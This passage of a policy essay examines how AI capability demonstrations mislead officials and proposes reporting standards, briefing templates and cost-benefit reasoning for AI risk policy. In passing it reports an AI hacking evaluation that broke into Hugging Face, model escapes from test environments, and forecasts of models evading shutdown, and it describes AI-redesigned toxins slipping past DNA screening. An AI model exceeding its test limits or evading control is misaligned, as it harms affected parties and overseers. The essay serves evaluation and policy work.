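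However, the study can't show that the film made anyone fatalistic, because it wasn't an experiment and had no comparison group. Also, 70 percent of the tweets were re-posts, and someone who tweets "I can't deal" may be joking. In health research, frightening messages usually persuade people somewhat, and they work better when they include useful advice.

News of cyber attacks can increase demand for action, according to a randomised experiment in which Snider, Shandler and colleagues showed simulated television reports to 1,022 Israelis. *Article Review #2*, a student's summary of their 2021 paper, reports that exposure to attacks affected support for intrusive security policies, and that people responded differently to lethal and non-lethal attacks. The participants were members of the public, who don't have to pay for or carry out the policies they support.

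A vivid demonstration probably helps get a subject discussed and may make people more willing to accept strong measures, but there is much less reason to think it helps them choose the right measures.

### Five distortions

The cases show five common ways in which demonstrations mislead people or lead to poor decisions:

- People read a possibility as a likelihood, as when a House subcommittee chairman cited $700 billion in losses from an Aurora-style blackout whose probability nobody had estimated.
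- Officials build policy around the scene they saw, as when the order that followed Mythos selected models for review only by their hacking ability.
- Secrecy stops outsiders from checking, as with the Fable 5 ban, where Amazon's report and the government's own assessments are all unpublished.
- Presenters gain from the alarm, as when a phone security company helped design Cyber ShockWave and launched a product the same day.
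- Attention fades, as it did after Eligible Receiver, when, as Herbert Lin put it to Sobczak, a loud alarm clock "doesn't mean you won't go back to sleep after a while".

Of these distortions, mistaking a possibility for a likelihood mostly leads to overreaction, while fading attention leads to under-reaction. Secrecy contributed to both by delaying repairs after Aurora and shielding the Fable 5 ban from scrutiny.

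These distortions also make each other worse. If a demonstration is secret, the only people who understand it may be those who gain from it. And if officials fix only the problem they were shown, they may have lost interest by the time someone points out the others.

### The charge of threat inflation

Brito and Watkins argued in 2011 that American officials and companies were inflating the cyber threat. They defined threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify".

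The main comparison is with the months before the Iraq war. In September 2002 The New York Times, relying on anonymous officials, reported that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the story on television, so one claim from inside the government seemed to have two sources. Technical experts at the Energy Department had concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

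Brito and Watkins found similarly weak evidence in a 2008 report by a CSIS commission, which warned that America was losing a battle in cyberspace. The commission noted that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared a probe to trying a doorknob to see if it is locked, which doesn't prove a break-in or even a problem. They accepted that criminals and hostile states posed real risks, but objected that the public could not verify the much larger claims of catastrophe.

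Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* called the subject worthy of debate but rejected their conclusions. Later attacks were stronger evidence against those conclusions. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, and a year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

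These attacks confirmed that hackers could cause blackouts and do billions of dollars of damage. But the Ukrainian utilities restored power within hours, partly by sending workers to operate equipment by hand, whereas American warnings had described blackouts lasting months. NotPetya was extremely expensive but did not collapse any country's infrastructure. It also spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, so routine patching would have prevented some of the damage.

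James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2015 that a "Cyber Armageddon" was not the threat the country faced. That judgement has held up better than either the most frightening scenarios or the view that the danger was mostly invented. But in a survey that year, Americans feared cyber terrorism more than anything except government corruption, even though identity theft and credit card fraud were far more likely to affect them.

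The definition of threat inflation is also hard to apply, because it requires a disinterested analysis to compare the warnings with, and for rare attacks there often isn't one. Brito and Watkins were right to ask for better evidence in 2011, and the later attacks on Ukraine don't change that. But weak public evidence doesn't show that a threat is small. By 2011 the Aurora test had shown that a cyber attack could destroy heavy machinery, and the utilities still hadn't fixed the problem.

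### Why under-reactions last longer

The cases include two clear overreactions, the plan to vaccinate millions of people against smallpox and the ban on Fable 5. They also include at least three under-reactions. Flaws remained unpatched after Eligible Receiver, no assessment of readiness followed Dark Winter, and repairs to the grid were still incomplete more than 13 years after Aurora.

The overreactions were much shorter. The vaccination campaign had nearly stopped within months, and the Fable 5 ban lasted 18 days. Both harmed identifiable people who could complain, such as vaccinated people with heart inflammation and customers who had lost a product. An unprotected generator has no victims until somebody attacks it. But an overreaction can also last for decades if the harm to each person is small or hard to see.

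Experience is a poor guide to unlikely disasters. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a government that does nothing has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without it. Even at 5 percent a year, the chance is about 60 percent. Officials will therefore usually seem to have been right if they neglected the danger and to have wasted money if they spent any on it.

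Officials can also earn more credit for a visible response, such as a new command, a presidential order or a ban, than for maintenance. Installing patches and checking hospital plans take years and rarely make the news, even though basic security would have stopped the teenagers in 1998 and probably many of the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026.

A demonstration can also falsely reassure officials if they treat a finished list of follow-up tasks, like the one after Cyber Storm, as proof of readiness. Similarly, a government could wrongly take the disappointing results of the 2025 laboratory trial as a reason to neglect biological risks that don't depend on AI, such as the gaps in DNA screening.

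The same psychology that produces overreaction can also help counter neglect. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein points out that people are far more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases where things really did go wrong. NotPetya is a better reminder than an invented blackout because its cost and causes are known. It's also less frightening, so it is less likely to win support for a remedy that doesn't fit the problem.

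## How to design and report an AI capability demonstration

The organisers of a demonstration can prevent many of these distortions before anyone sees it. They have to decide what claim to test, whose ability the claim is about, what to compare that ability with, what counts as success, how many attempts to make, how much human help to give, and who will check the result.

"This model, starting with one employee's password, can take over a copy of a utility's control system" is specific enough to test, while "AI can hack the power grid" is too vague. CSIS wants evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor, and the bottleneck that the model removes. A precise claim shows the audience where the evidence stops and prevents them from mistaking success at one step for success along the whole path to harm, as readers did when they thought the NSA had hacked the grid in 1997.

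Many tests use a safe substitute for the dangerous task, such as growing a harmless virus. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that failure at the substitute is reassuring only if anyone able to do the dangerous task could also do the substitute. Success is alarming only under the reverse assumption, that anyone able to do the substitute could also do the dangerous task. Organisers should state and justify the assumption they rely on.

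Describing the participants' expertise keeps the audience from assuming that anyone could do what an expert did. It also keeps them from treating a beginner's failure as strong evidence about what a trained biologist could do. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in which they complain that developers may call a model "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

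Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model alone, and people with the model. Red-team reports rarely include the first condition, and without it an audience may credit the model with things a search engine would have provided. The model-alone condition shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers.

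Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing performance with AI by performance without it. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat that as the most serious kind of warning. With small groups, chance alone can produce this result. Suppose one of ten people succeeds with the model and none of ten succeeds without it. Even if the model made no difference, a single success would fall in the AI group half the time.

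Organisers should define success before they see any results, so that they can't pick whichever measure looks best. When the Firefox test excluded the two easiest bugs, Mythos's success rate was 85 percent if partial control counted and 4 percent if it didn't. Either definition is defensible if it is chosen beforehand. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they registered their criteria in advance. A public plan might reveal dangerous methods, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep a confidential register.

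### One success in how many attempts?

Suppose a method works once in 50 tries on average. The chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so it succeeds at least once in 50 tries about 64 percent of the time. A report of one success therefore needs to include the number of attempts, or the audience may think the method is reliable.

Even one success in 50 attempts leaves the true success rate very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.05 to 11 percent. Fifty failures wouldn't prove safety either, since a method with a 2 percent success rate would fail all 50 attempts more than a third of the time.

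A low success rate matters less when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic could afford about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, and so could many criminals. But an attacker whose first failure sets off an alarm may not get a second try. Organisers should report what each attempt cost and what happened when attempts failed.

The report should list who chose the target, what hints and tools the model received, and when someone stepped in. Without these details, people may conclude that the model acted alone, as many did when they heard that GPT-4 had hired a TaskRabbit worker. Giving a model too little help can make it look less capable than it is. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that a model tested only with its safeguards on can look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. They want developers to specify the exact model version, the active safeguards, and the techniques testers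 used to get the best performance.

Someone with no stake in the result should repeat the test. Otherwise the audience may think a result is general when it depends on the organisers' set-up or on what they chose to show. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

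### Redesigned toxins and a patch before publication

A study published in Science in October 2025 is a good model, especially for disclosure. Two years earlier, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI protein-design tools could disguise a toxin from the software that screens DNA orders. Most of this software compares orders with known dangerous sequences, but a protein's sequence can change a great deal while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same.

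Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used AI to produce thousands of variants of the toxin ricin. They tested the variants with two large DNA suppliers, whose filters did not detect them, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*.

The full study used three open-source AI models to generate 76,080 sequences based on 72 natural proteins, mostly toxins. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that four developers' screening tools missed hundreds of potentially dangerous designs. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the developers patched their software, the tools caught an average of 97 percent of the designs that computer predictions rated more likely to work.

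The researchers alerted the suppliers' trade consortium and federal biosecurity experts, and helped create the patches before publishing. They also let IBBIS, an independent nonprofit, decide who may see the sensitive data. Jake Beal, who worked on the patches, said there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind" someone already in the room. The team therefore included people with the skills and tools to repeat the experiment within hours. This approach was much better than the secrecy that followed the Aurora test.

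After the patches, about 3 percent of the more plausible designs still got past the software. If each design had an independent 3 percent chance of getting through, someone who ordered 30 would have a 60 percent chance of getting at least one through, but would also trigger about 29 alarms.

The researchers had not made any of the proteins, so nobody knew whether the disguised toxins would work. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, pointed this out in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, but noted that treaties on biological weapons might rule out such a test. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) later tried the method on harmless proteins in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, and found that AI could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and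 evaded screening. The original study had therefore demonstrated a gap in the software, but not a practical way to obtain a working toxin. The laboratory check was not fully independent, because Wittmann, Horvitz and one other author had also worked on the original study.

A buyer might also order a gene in pieces. To test this, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments (*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, July 2026). Two of the four patched tools reliably caught fragments as short as 50 DNA letters, the length tools were meant to handle by October 2026 under US guidance. The other two improved with upgrades. All four would fail if AI could design working proteins that shared less than about 30 percent of their sequence with natural ones. Current models mostly can't, but no tool that screens by predicted function instead of sequence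 is ready for use.

Better software also can't help when suppliers don't use it or don't check their customers. Screening is voluntary, and some laboratories can make DNA on their own machines. In the MIT test with the 1918 influenza virus, 12 of the 13 members of the suppliers' consortium that received orders shipped fragments, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

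A briefing on the study should also mention how rare suspicious orders seem to be. Co-author James Diggans said his company, Twist Bioscience, had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. This is useful evidence about intent, but it excludes any dangerous orders the company didn't recognise.

### Reporting standards and the right to publish

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts for their reporting standard, which includes a three-page template. They designed it for written and computer-based tests of models, and it gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people. It assesses how clearly a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test. But it covers two things that officials would rarely think to request: how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether there was notable disagreement about what they meant.

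CSIS also wants evaluators to report the physical obstacles that remain and whether the same ability helps defenders. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, outside experts to review the justifications, and regulators to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They also believe that many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so this rule could stop most frontier development. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even if regulators didn't halt development over them.

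Some details are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent body, which would add a statement to the developer's report. The value of that statement depends on what the body is free to write.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promises in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish its results. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions.

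Redactions can remove much of a report's evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

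The outsiders could also disagree in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed but praised the choice of evaluators.

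Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential. This right seems to be the minimum any outside evaluator should accept. Without it, readers can't tell a complete report from one whose most important evidence the company removed.

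Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators should try to verify or falsify a specific safety claim the developer has made. The same approach would suit demonstrations. The presenter would write down the claim, and an outsider would try to disprove it.

### What to put beside the picture

The most important limits belong in the same sentence as the claim, because people who repeat a claim tend to drop caveats that appear on a later page. "Mythos took over the test network in three of ten attempts, with nobody defending it" is harder to misquote than a claim with its limits in a footnote. If the organisers show a recording of a success, they should also show a typical attempt, which would be a failure for a method that works once in 50 tries.

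The briefing should also cover what the organisers assumed, what people could already do with other tools, and which fix would help most. It should name whoever has the authority to make it, since organisers have often shown demonstrations to people who couldn't act on them.

The people who ran the test should describe it, because they know it best. Someone with no stake in the result should then explain its implications, and a person who runs the relevant defences should be there to answer questions. In the Fable 5 case, officials could have held a short meeting with the Amazon researchers and an independent tester before acting.

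### Deliberately frightening demonstrations

Some people who worry about AI want demonstrations designed to frighten. One proposal is to show leaders of several countries, without hurting anyone, an AI system that could clearly threaten them personally. Supporters compare this to shooting an apple with a gun, which would convince someone who had laughed at an explanation of how guns work.

Critics argue that a capability demonstration persuades only people who doubted the capability. An official may accept that a model can hack a bank but expect the company or the government to keep it under control. Another hacking demonstration gives that official no reason to change their mind. It also doesn't address the view that a sufficiently intelligent AI will become kind. Other people think an AI takeover is impossible, and nobody can safely stage one for them. Programmers may also examine the code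 afterwards and decide the result was obvious, even if they wouldn't have predicted it. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking the audience to write down predictions before the demonstration.

The critics are right about what a demonstration can prove, and the 2012 Senate simulation fits their argument, since the senators mainly disagreed about regulation. But many officials have never formed a firm view of what AI can do, and a good demonstration can help them form one. It is also better than a warning without evidence. If alarm alone wins influence, people with false warnings will use it too, whereas a demonstration requires at least something to work.

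Staging a dangerous act can cause real harm. In 1986 an Aeroflot captain crashed an airliner while trying to show his first officer that he could land without seeing the runway. OpenAI's hacking evaluation was also meant only as a test, but it ended in a break-in at Hugging Face.

Organisers should not design a demonstration to frighten people, though it is fine if an accurate one does. Aiming for fear encourages them to look for the most alarming scenario instead of the most likely one, and leaders who feel personally threatened may protect themselves first. Organisers would do better to ask the audience what they doubt and test that. If an official trusts existing defences, for example, the model should attack a network with defenders.

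### A one-page briefing template

The example below is invented. It includes only one success, which is too little evidence that the model helped. Viewers could not tell this from a video of that success.

| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| **Claim:** what exactly did you test? | A model can lock the patient records on a copy of a hospital's network, starting from one stolen password |
| **People:** whose ability is in question? | Computing students with no hacking experience |
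| **Success:** how did you define it, and when? | All records locked within eight hours; registered before the first attempt |
| **Result:** how many attempts, at what cost? | 1 success in 50 attempts, at $40 each; 31 failures set off an alarm |
| **Comparison:** what happened without the model? | Similar students with a search engine had no successes in 50 attempts; the difference could easily be chance |
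| **Help:** what did staff do? | Supplied the password and restarted the model twice during the successful attempt |
| **Assumptions:** what did you not test? | How an attacker would get the password; whether the hospital could restore its records from backups |
| **Outside check:** who repeated it, and what can they publish? | A government laboratory had no successes in 20 attempts; it published everything without redactions |
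| **Interests:** what does the presenter gain? | The presenter's company sells security software to hospitals |
| **Repair:** what would help, and who can order it? | A second login step; hospitals can add it now, and the health department can require it |
| **Date:** which model, and when will you test again? | The best public model of November 2026; repeat in six months or after a major release |

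## How much policy should follow from a demonstration

After reading a good briefing on a demonstration, an official has to decide how much the result should change their mind, and then whether any proposed measure is worth its cost. Simple arithmetic helps with both decisions.

### From a result to a belief

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a new model poses a serious risk. In 1,000 such situations, the risk would be serious in 50. Suppose a demonstration would succeed 90 percent of the time when the risk is serious and 60 percent of the time when it isn't, because a skilled team under favorable conditions can usually get something to work. It would then succeed in 45 of the 50 serious cases and in 570 of the other 950. Only 45 of those 615 successes come from serious cases, so seeing one should raise the official's estimate to about 7 percent.

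A controlled trial might find a large effect 60 percent of the time when the risk is serious and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. Across 1,000 cases, that makes 30 true alarms and 95 false ones, so a positive result raises the probability that the risk is serious from the same 5 percent to 24 percent. The trial misses serious risks more often than the demonstration does, but its positive result is much stronger evidence because risks that aren't serious rarely produce one.

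It would take five successful demonstrations to shift the official's belief more than one positive trial would, and only if each was independent of the others, which is unlikely if the same team stages them all. A failed demonstration would be very informative, since it would lower that belief to 1.3 percent, but organisers seldom show failures to an audience.

These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones exactly. But an official can ask how likely the same result would have been if the model were harmless. If much weaker models can do the same thing, as with the bypass that led to the Fable 5 ban, the demonstration should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the model is dangerous.

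A single percentage can also hide how little anyone knows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on at least one side and possibly on as many as four. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, and thinking harder won't narrow the range. An official in this position should try several starting estimates. A demonstration that raises an estimate of 5 percent to 7 would raise one of 1 percent to 1.5, and one of 20 percent to 27.

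### What would change sceptics' and worriers' minds

Starting beliefs about AI differ by much more than that. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates.

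The question whose answer was expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. The table gives each group's median answers.

| | Sceptics | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
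| Chance that testers find these abilities by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 1.0% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.10% | 22.8% |

The finding would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, but only to 1 percent. A tenfold increase is more than the trial in the example above would justify. Some of the worriers would expect danger sooner, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time.

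Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the worriers becoming slightly less worried if nobody finds these abilities. For the typical pair of one sceptic and one worrier, settling the question would shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average. If testers did find the abilities, that gap would grow to about 30 points.

The figures are fragile. The sceptics' median estimate after a positive finding was 1 percent when they spent about an hour on the question, but 0.25 percent when they spent about ten minutes on a nearly identical one. The views of 22 people in 2023 are also a poor guide to what officials think now. But the sceptics' reasons are useful to anyone planning a demonstration. Theoretical arguments did little to persuade them, and they said that evidence of dangerous abilities in real systems would persuade them much more. Faster economic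 growth and a legal requirement to test models, both frequent topics in AI debates, would not have changed the median member's estimate in either group.

People who disagree this much can still agree on policy. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Whether a 1 percent risk justifies a measure depends on how burdensome the measure is and how much harm it prevents.

### What a measure is worth

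The value of a measure is the probability of the harm, times the loss, times the share of the loss it would prevent. Suppose the expected loss over the next year is $10 billion if the risk is serious. A filter on dangerous requests would cost $60 million and prevent a tenth of the loss. Withdrawing the model for a year would cost $1 billion and prevent half.

| Belief that the risk is serious | Value of the filter (cost: $60 million) | Value of the withdrawal (cost: $1 billion) |
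|---|---|---|
| 5%, before any evidence | $50 million | $250 million |
| 7.3%, after the demonstration | $73 million | $366 million |
| 24%, after the trial instead | $240 million | $1.2 billion |

The demonstration justifies the filter but not the withdrawal. The filter breaks even at a 6 percent probability and the withdrawal at 20 percent. Even after a positive trial, the withdrawal is barely worth its cost if the filter is already running, because it would prevent half of the remaining $9 billion in harm, an expected benefit of $1.08 billion.

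An official who has seen the demonstration could also run the trial before deciding. The trial has about a 14 percent chance of a positive result, which would raise the official's belief from 7.3 to 32 percent and make the withdrawal worth about $600 million more than it costs. Running the trial first is therefore worth about $83 million, far more than most trials cost, unless much of the harm would happen before the result arrives.

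The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the loss were $100 billion, the withdrawal would break even at a 2 percent probability, and the demonstration wouldn't be needed to justify it. Advocates can therefore defend almost any measure by assuming a large enough catastrophe. The best check on this argument is the share of the loss that the measure would prevent. If rival models offer the same ability, withdrawing one model might prevent 2 percent of the loss instead of half. At a 24 percent probability and a $10 billion loss, the withdrawal would then be worth $48 million, but it costs $1 billion.

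### Deciding in advance

One way to avoid improvising is an if-then commitment, which ties a specific test result to an action prepared in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that will add security, restrict access and monitor use if its model can meaningfully help novices make and deploy biological or similar weapons. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed.

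*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) argues that if-then commitments should suit both sceptics and worriers. Painter, METR's policy director, helped develop the idea. If the sceptics are right, no model triggers the action and they lose nothing, and if they are wrong, a response is ready. Nobody has to predict when the dangerous ability will arrive.

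This works only if people can tell when the condition has been met. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), most companies' thresholds are qualitative or describe abilities rather than the amount of risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm, which would fit the calculations above. But its calculation for biology lacks experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, which are a key input. For loss of control over AI, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) expresses doubt that current methods can set a precise threshold at all.

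Models also become too capable for the tests to measure. Painter describes research tasks that METR designed to take experts an eight-hour day. In early 2025, models already did about as well on them as the experts had done after two hours. Once models pass every task that testers can devise, a developer can no longer argue that its model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause harm, and has to show that its safeguards work.

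The "then" part of an if-then commitment can fail too. Anthropic's original policy implied that it would pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment, arguing that less careful rivals would overtake it. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could be extremely expensive, and that the policy always had an escape clause. They disliked the change at first but decided that it was better for the company to be honest than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow. Anthropic now promises regular risk reports instead, which still rely largely on its own judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0.

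It is reasonable to let a company make small commitments voluntarily, such as adding a filter, because its rivals' behaviour won't matter much. A voluntary commitment to stop selling its main product is less reliable, because the company will face the most pressure to reinterpret the test just when the commitment matters most. Only a law that also binds its competitors removes that pressure. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic itself asked Congress in June 2026 for compulsory independent tests and a government power to block dangerous releases.

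### A second test before a drastic step

Anthropic later circulated a draft bill that would require confirmation of a danger before the government blocked a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, independent evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal court. The danger would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

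Safety advocates were angry that the evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they tested. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This is a serious flaw, because the value of a confirmation rule depends on the quality of the evaluators.

Requiring imminence also works poorly for rare catastrophes. A 5 percent chance of losing $100 billion within the next two years is an expected loss of $5 billion, five times the bill's threshold, but a judge could easily decide it isn't imminent.

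The choice of second test matters as much as who runs it. In the earlier example, the official's belief rises from 7.3 to 10.6 percent if an independent team successfully repeats the demonstration, but to 32 percent if the team runs the controlled trial and gets a positive result. A confirmation rule should therefore require a test that would probably come out differently if the danger were small. Sometimes this takes an afternoon, as when testers try the same task on an older model. A laboratory trial takes months, and officials could not act during that time if the rule required a trial before any action.

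### Measures that expire

Making a measure temporary reduces its benefits along with its costs. Two weeks of the withdrawal would cost about $38 million. If the danger is spread evenly over the year, those two weeks would prevent only about $14 million of expected loss at a belief of 7.3 percent, so the short version would also cost more than it saves. If half of the year's danger falls in those two weeks, perhaps because attackers have learned of a flaw that defenders haven't fixed, it would prevent about $183 million. A short suspension therefore makes sense when the danger is concentrated at the start, or when officials will use the time to run a test that could change their decision.

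Expiry dates also don't guarantee that a measure will end. Congress passed the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. National emergencies end by default after a year under US law, but presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979. US export controls stayed in force under a declared emergency from 2001 to 2018 because the law authorizing them had lapsed.

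An expiry date can still lead to useful debate. When one of the two remaining Patriot Act powers came up for renewal in 2015, after Edward Snowden had revealed how the government was using it, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A power would be harder to renew without scrutiny if officials had to present new evidence each time and someone outside the agency using it had to approve the renewal.

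Officials should also have to publish their reasons. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States had no clear answer on who should make such a decision, what evidence should trigger it, or how the public would know it was justified. A public statement could name the harm, the test, the comparison with other models and the smaller remedies officials had rejected, without revealing how to carry out an attack. A court could see the details left out. Publishing reasons would slow officials down slightly, and some would be deliberately vague, but it would give the affected company something specific to dispute.

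### Acting early

There may be no proof that an AI model has a catastrophic ability until somebody uses it. AI also changes quickly. At the rate the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow almost sixfold in a year. Governments take years to hire experts and write laws, so they have to start before the danger is certain.

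Delay can also produce worse rules. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) criticised Trump's postponement of the testing order in May and warned that the alternative to well-considered regulation was regulation that is "indiscriminate and panicked later". The export ban came 17 days after the article. But Trump had signed a version of the order by then, so officials went around a process that already existed on paper.

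Demonstrations can create a chance to legislate that may not last. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the Mythos announcement motivated her to support a federal AI safety bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to LawAI.

The best early measures would be useful whatever the next test finds. LawAI (2026) calls this approach "radical optionality", in which governments quickly build the expertise, sources of information and legal powers they might need, while avoiding heavy rules for now. After the escapes from test environments in summer 2026, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reports and clearly defined government powers before the next major incident. Reporting requirements impose little burden and are easy to repeal, but officials could misuse new legal powers.

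### Holding back

New powers tend to remain in place, as the emergency laws show, and they can protect the largest companies from competition. Painter mentions that some AI developers have fewer than 30 employees, and that one person said meeting the proposed security requirements might mean stopping all other work. The same requirements would barely affect a company with thousands of staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May order, acknowledged that officials could favor some companies over others if they helped choose which "trusted partners" get early access to a model. They also acknowledged that a 90-day review is a real drawback in a fast-moving industry.

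Exempting small companies solves only part of this. Anthropic's June proposal covered developers that trained models using more than a set amount of computation and had either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. That spares start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. LawAI has suggested a different trigger, under which a rule would take effect only once software could cheaply check whether a model was covered. In its example, the check would cost at most $10,000 per model and be wrong no more than 1 percent of the time. This would help small developers, but an official who disliked the rule could delay it by not declaring that such software exists.

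The case for early action is strongest when a mistake would be permanent, as with the release of an open model. Early action also makes more sense if the ability is spreading faster than defenders can prepare, or if no useful test could finish in time. Restraint makes more sense if there is evidence that existing tools already offer the same help, if a quick test could settle the question, or if the proposed measure would take away tools defenders rely on.

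An open model from a small company may be a hard case, because a long review could ruin the developer. The government could pay for the test and promise an answer within a fixed number of days.
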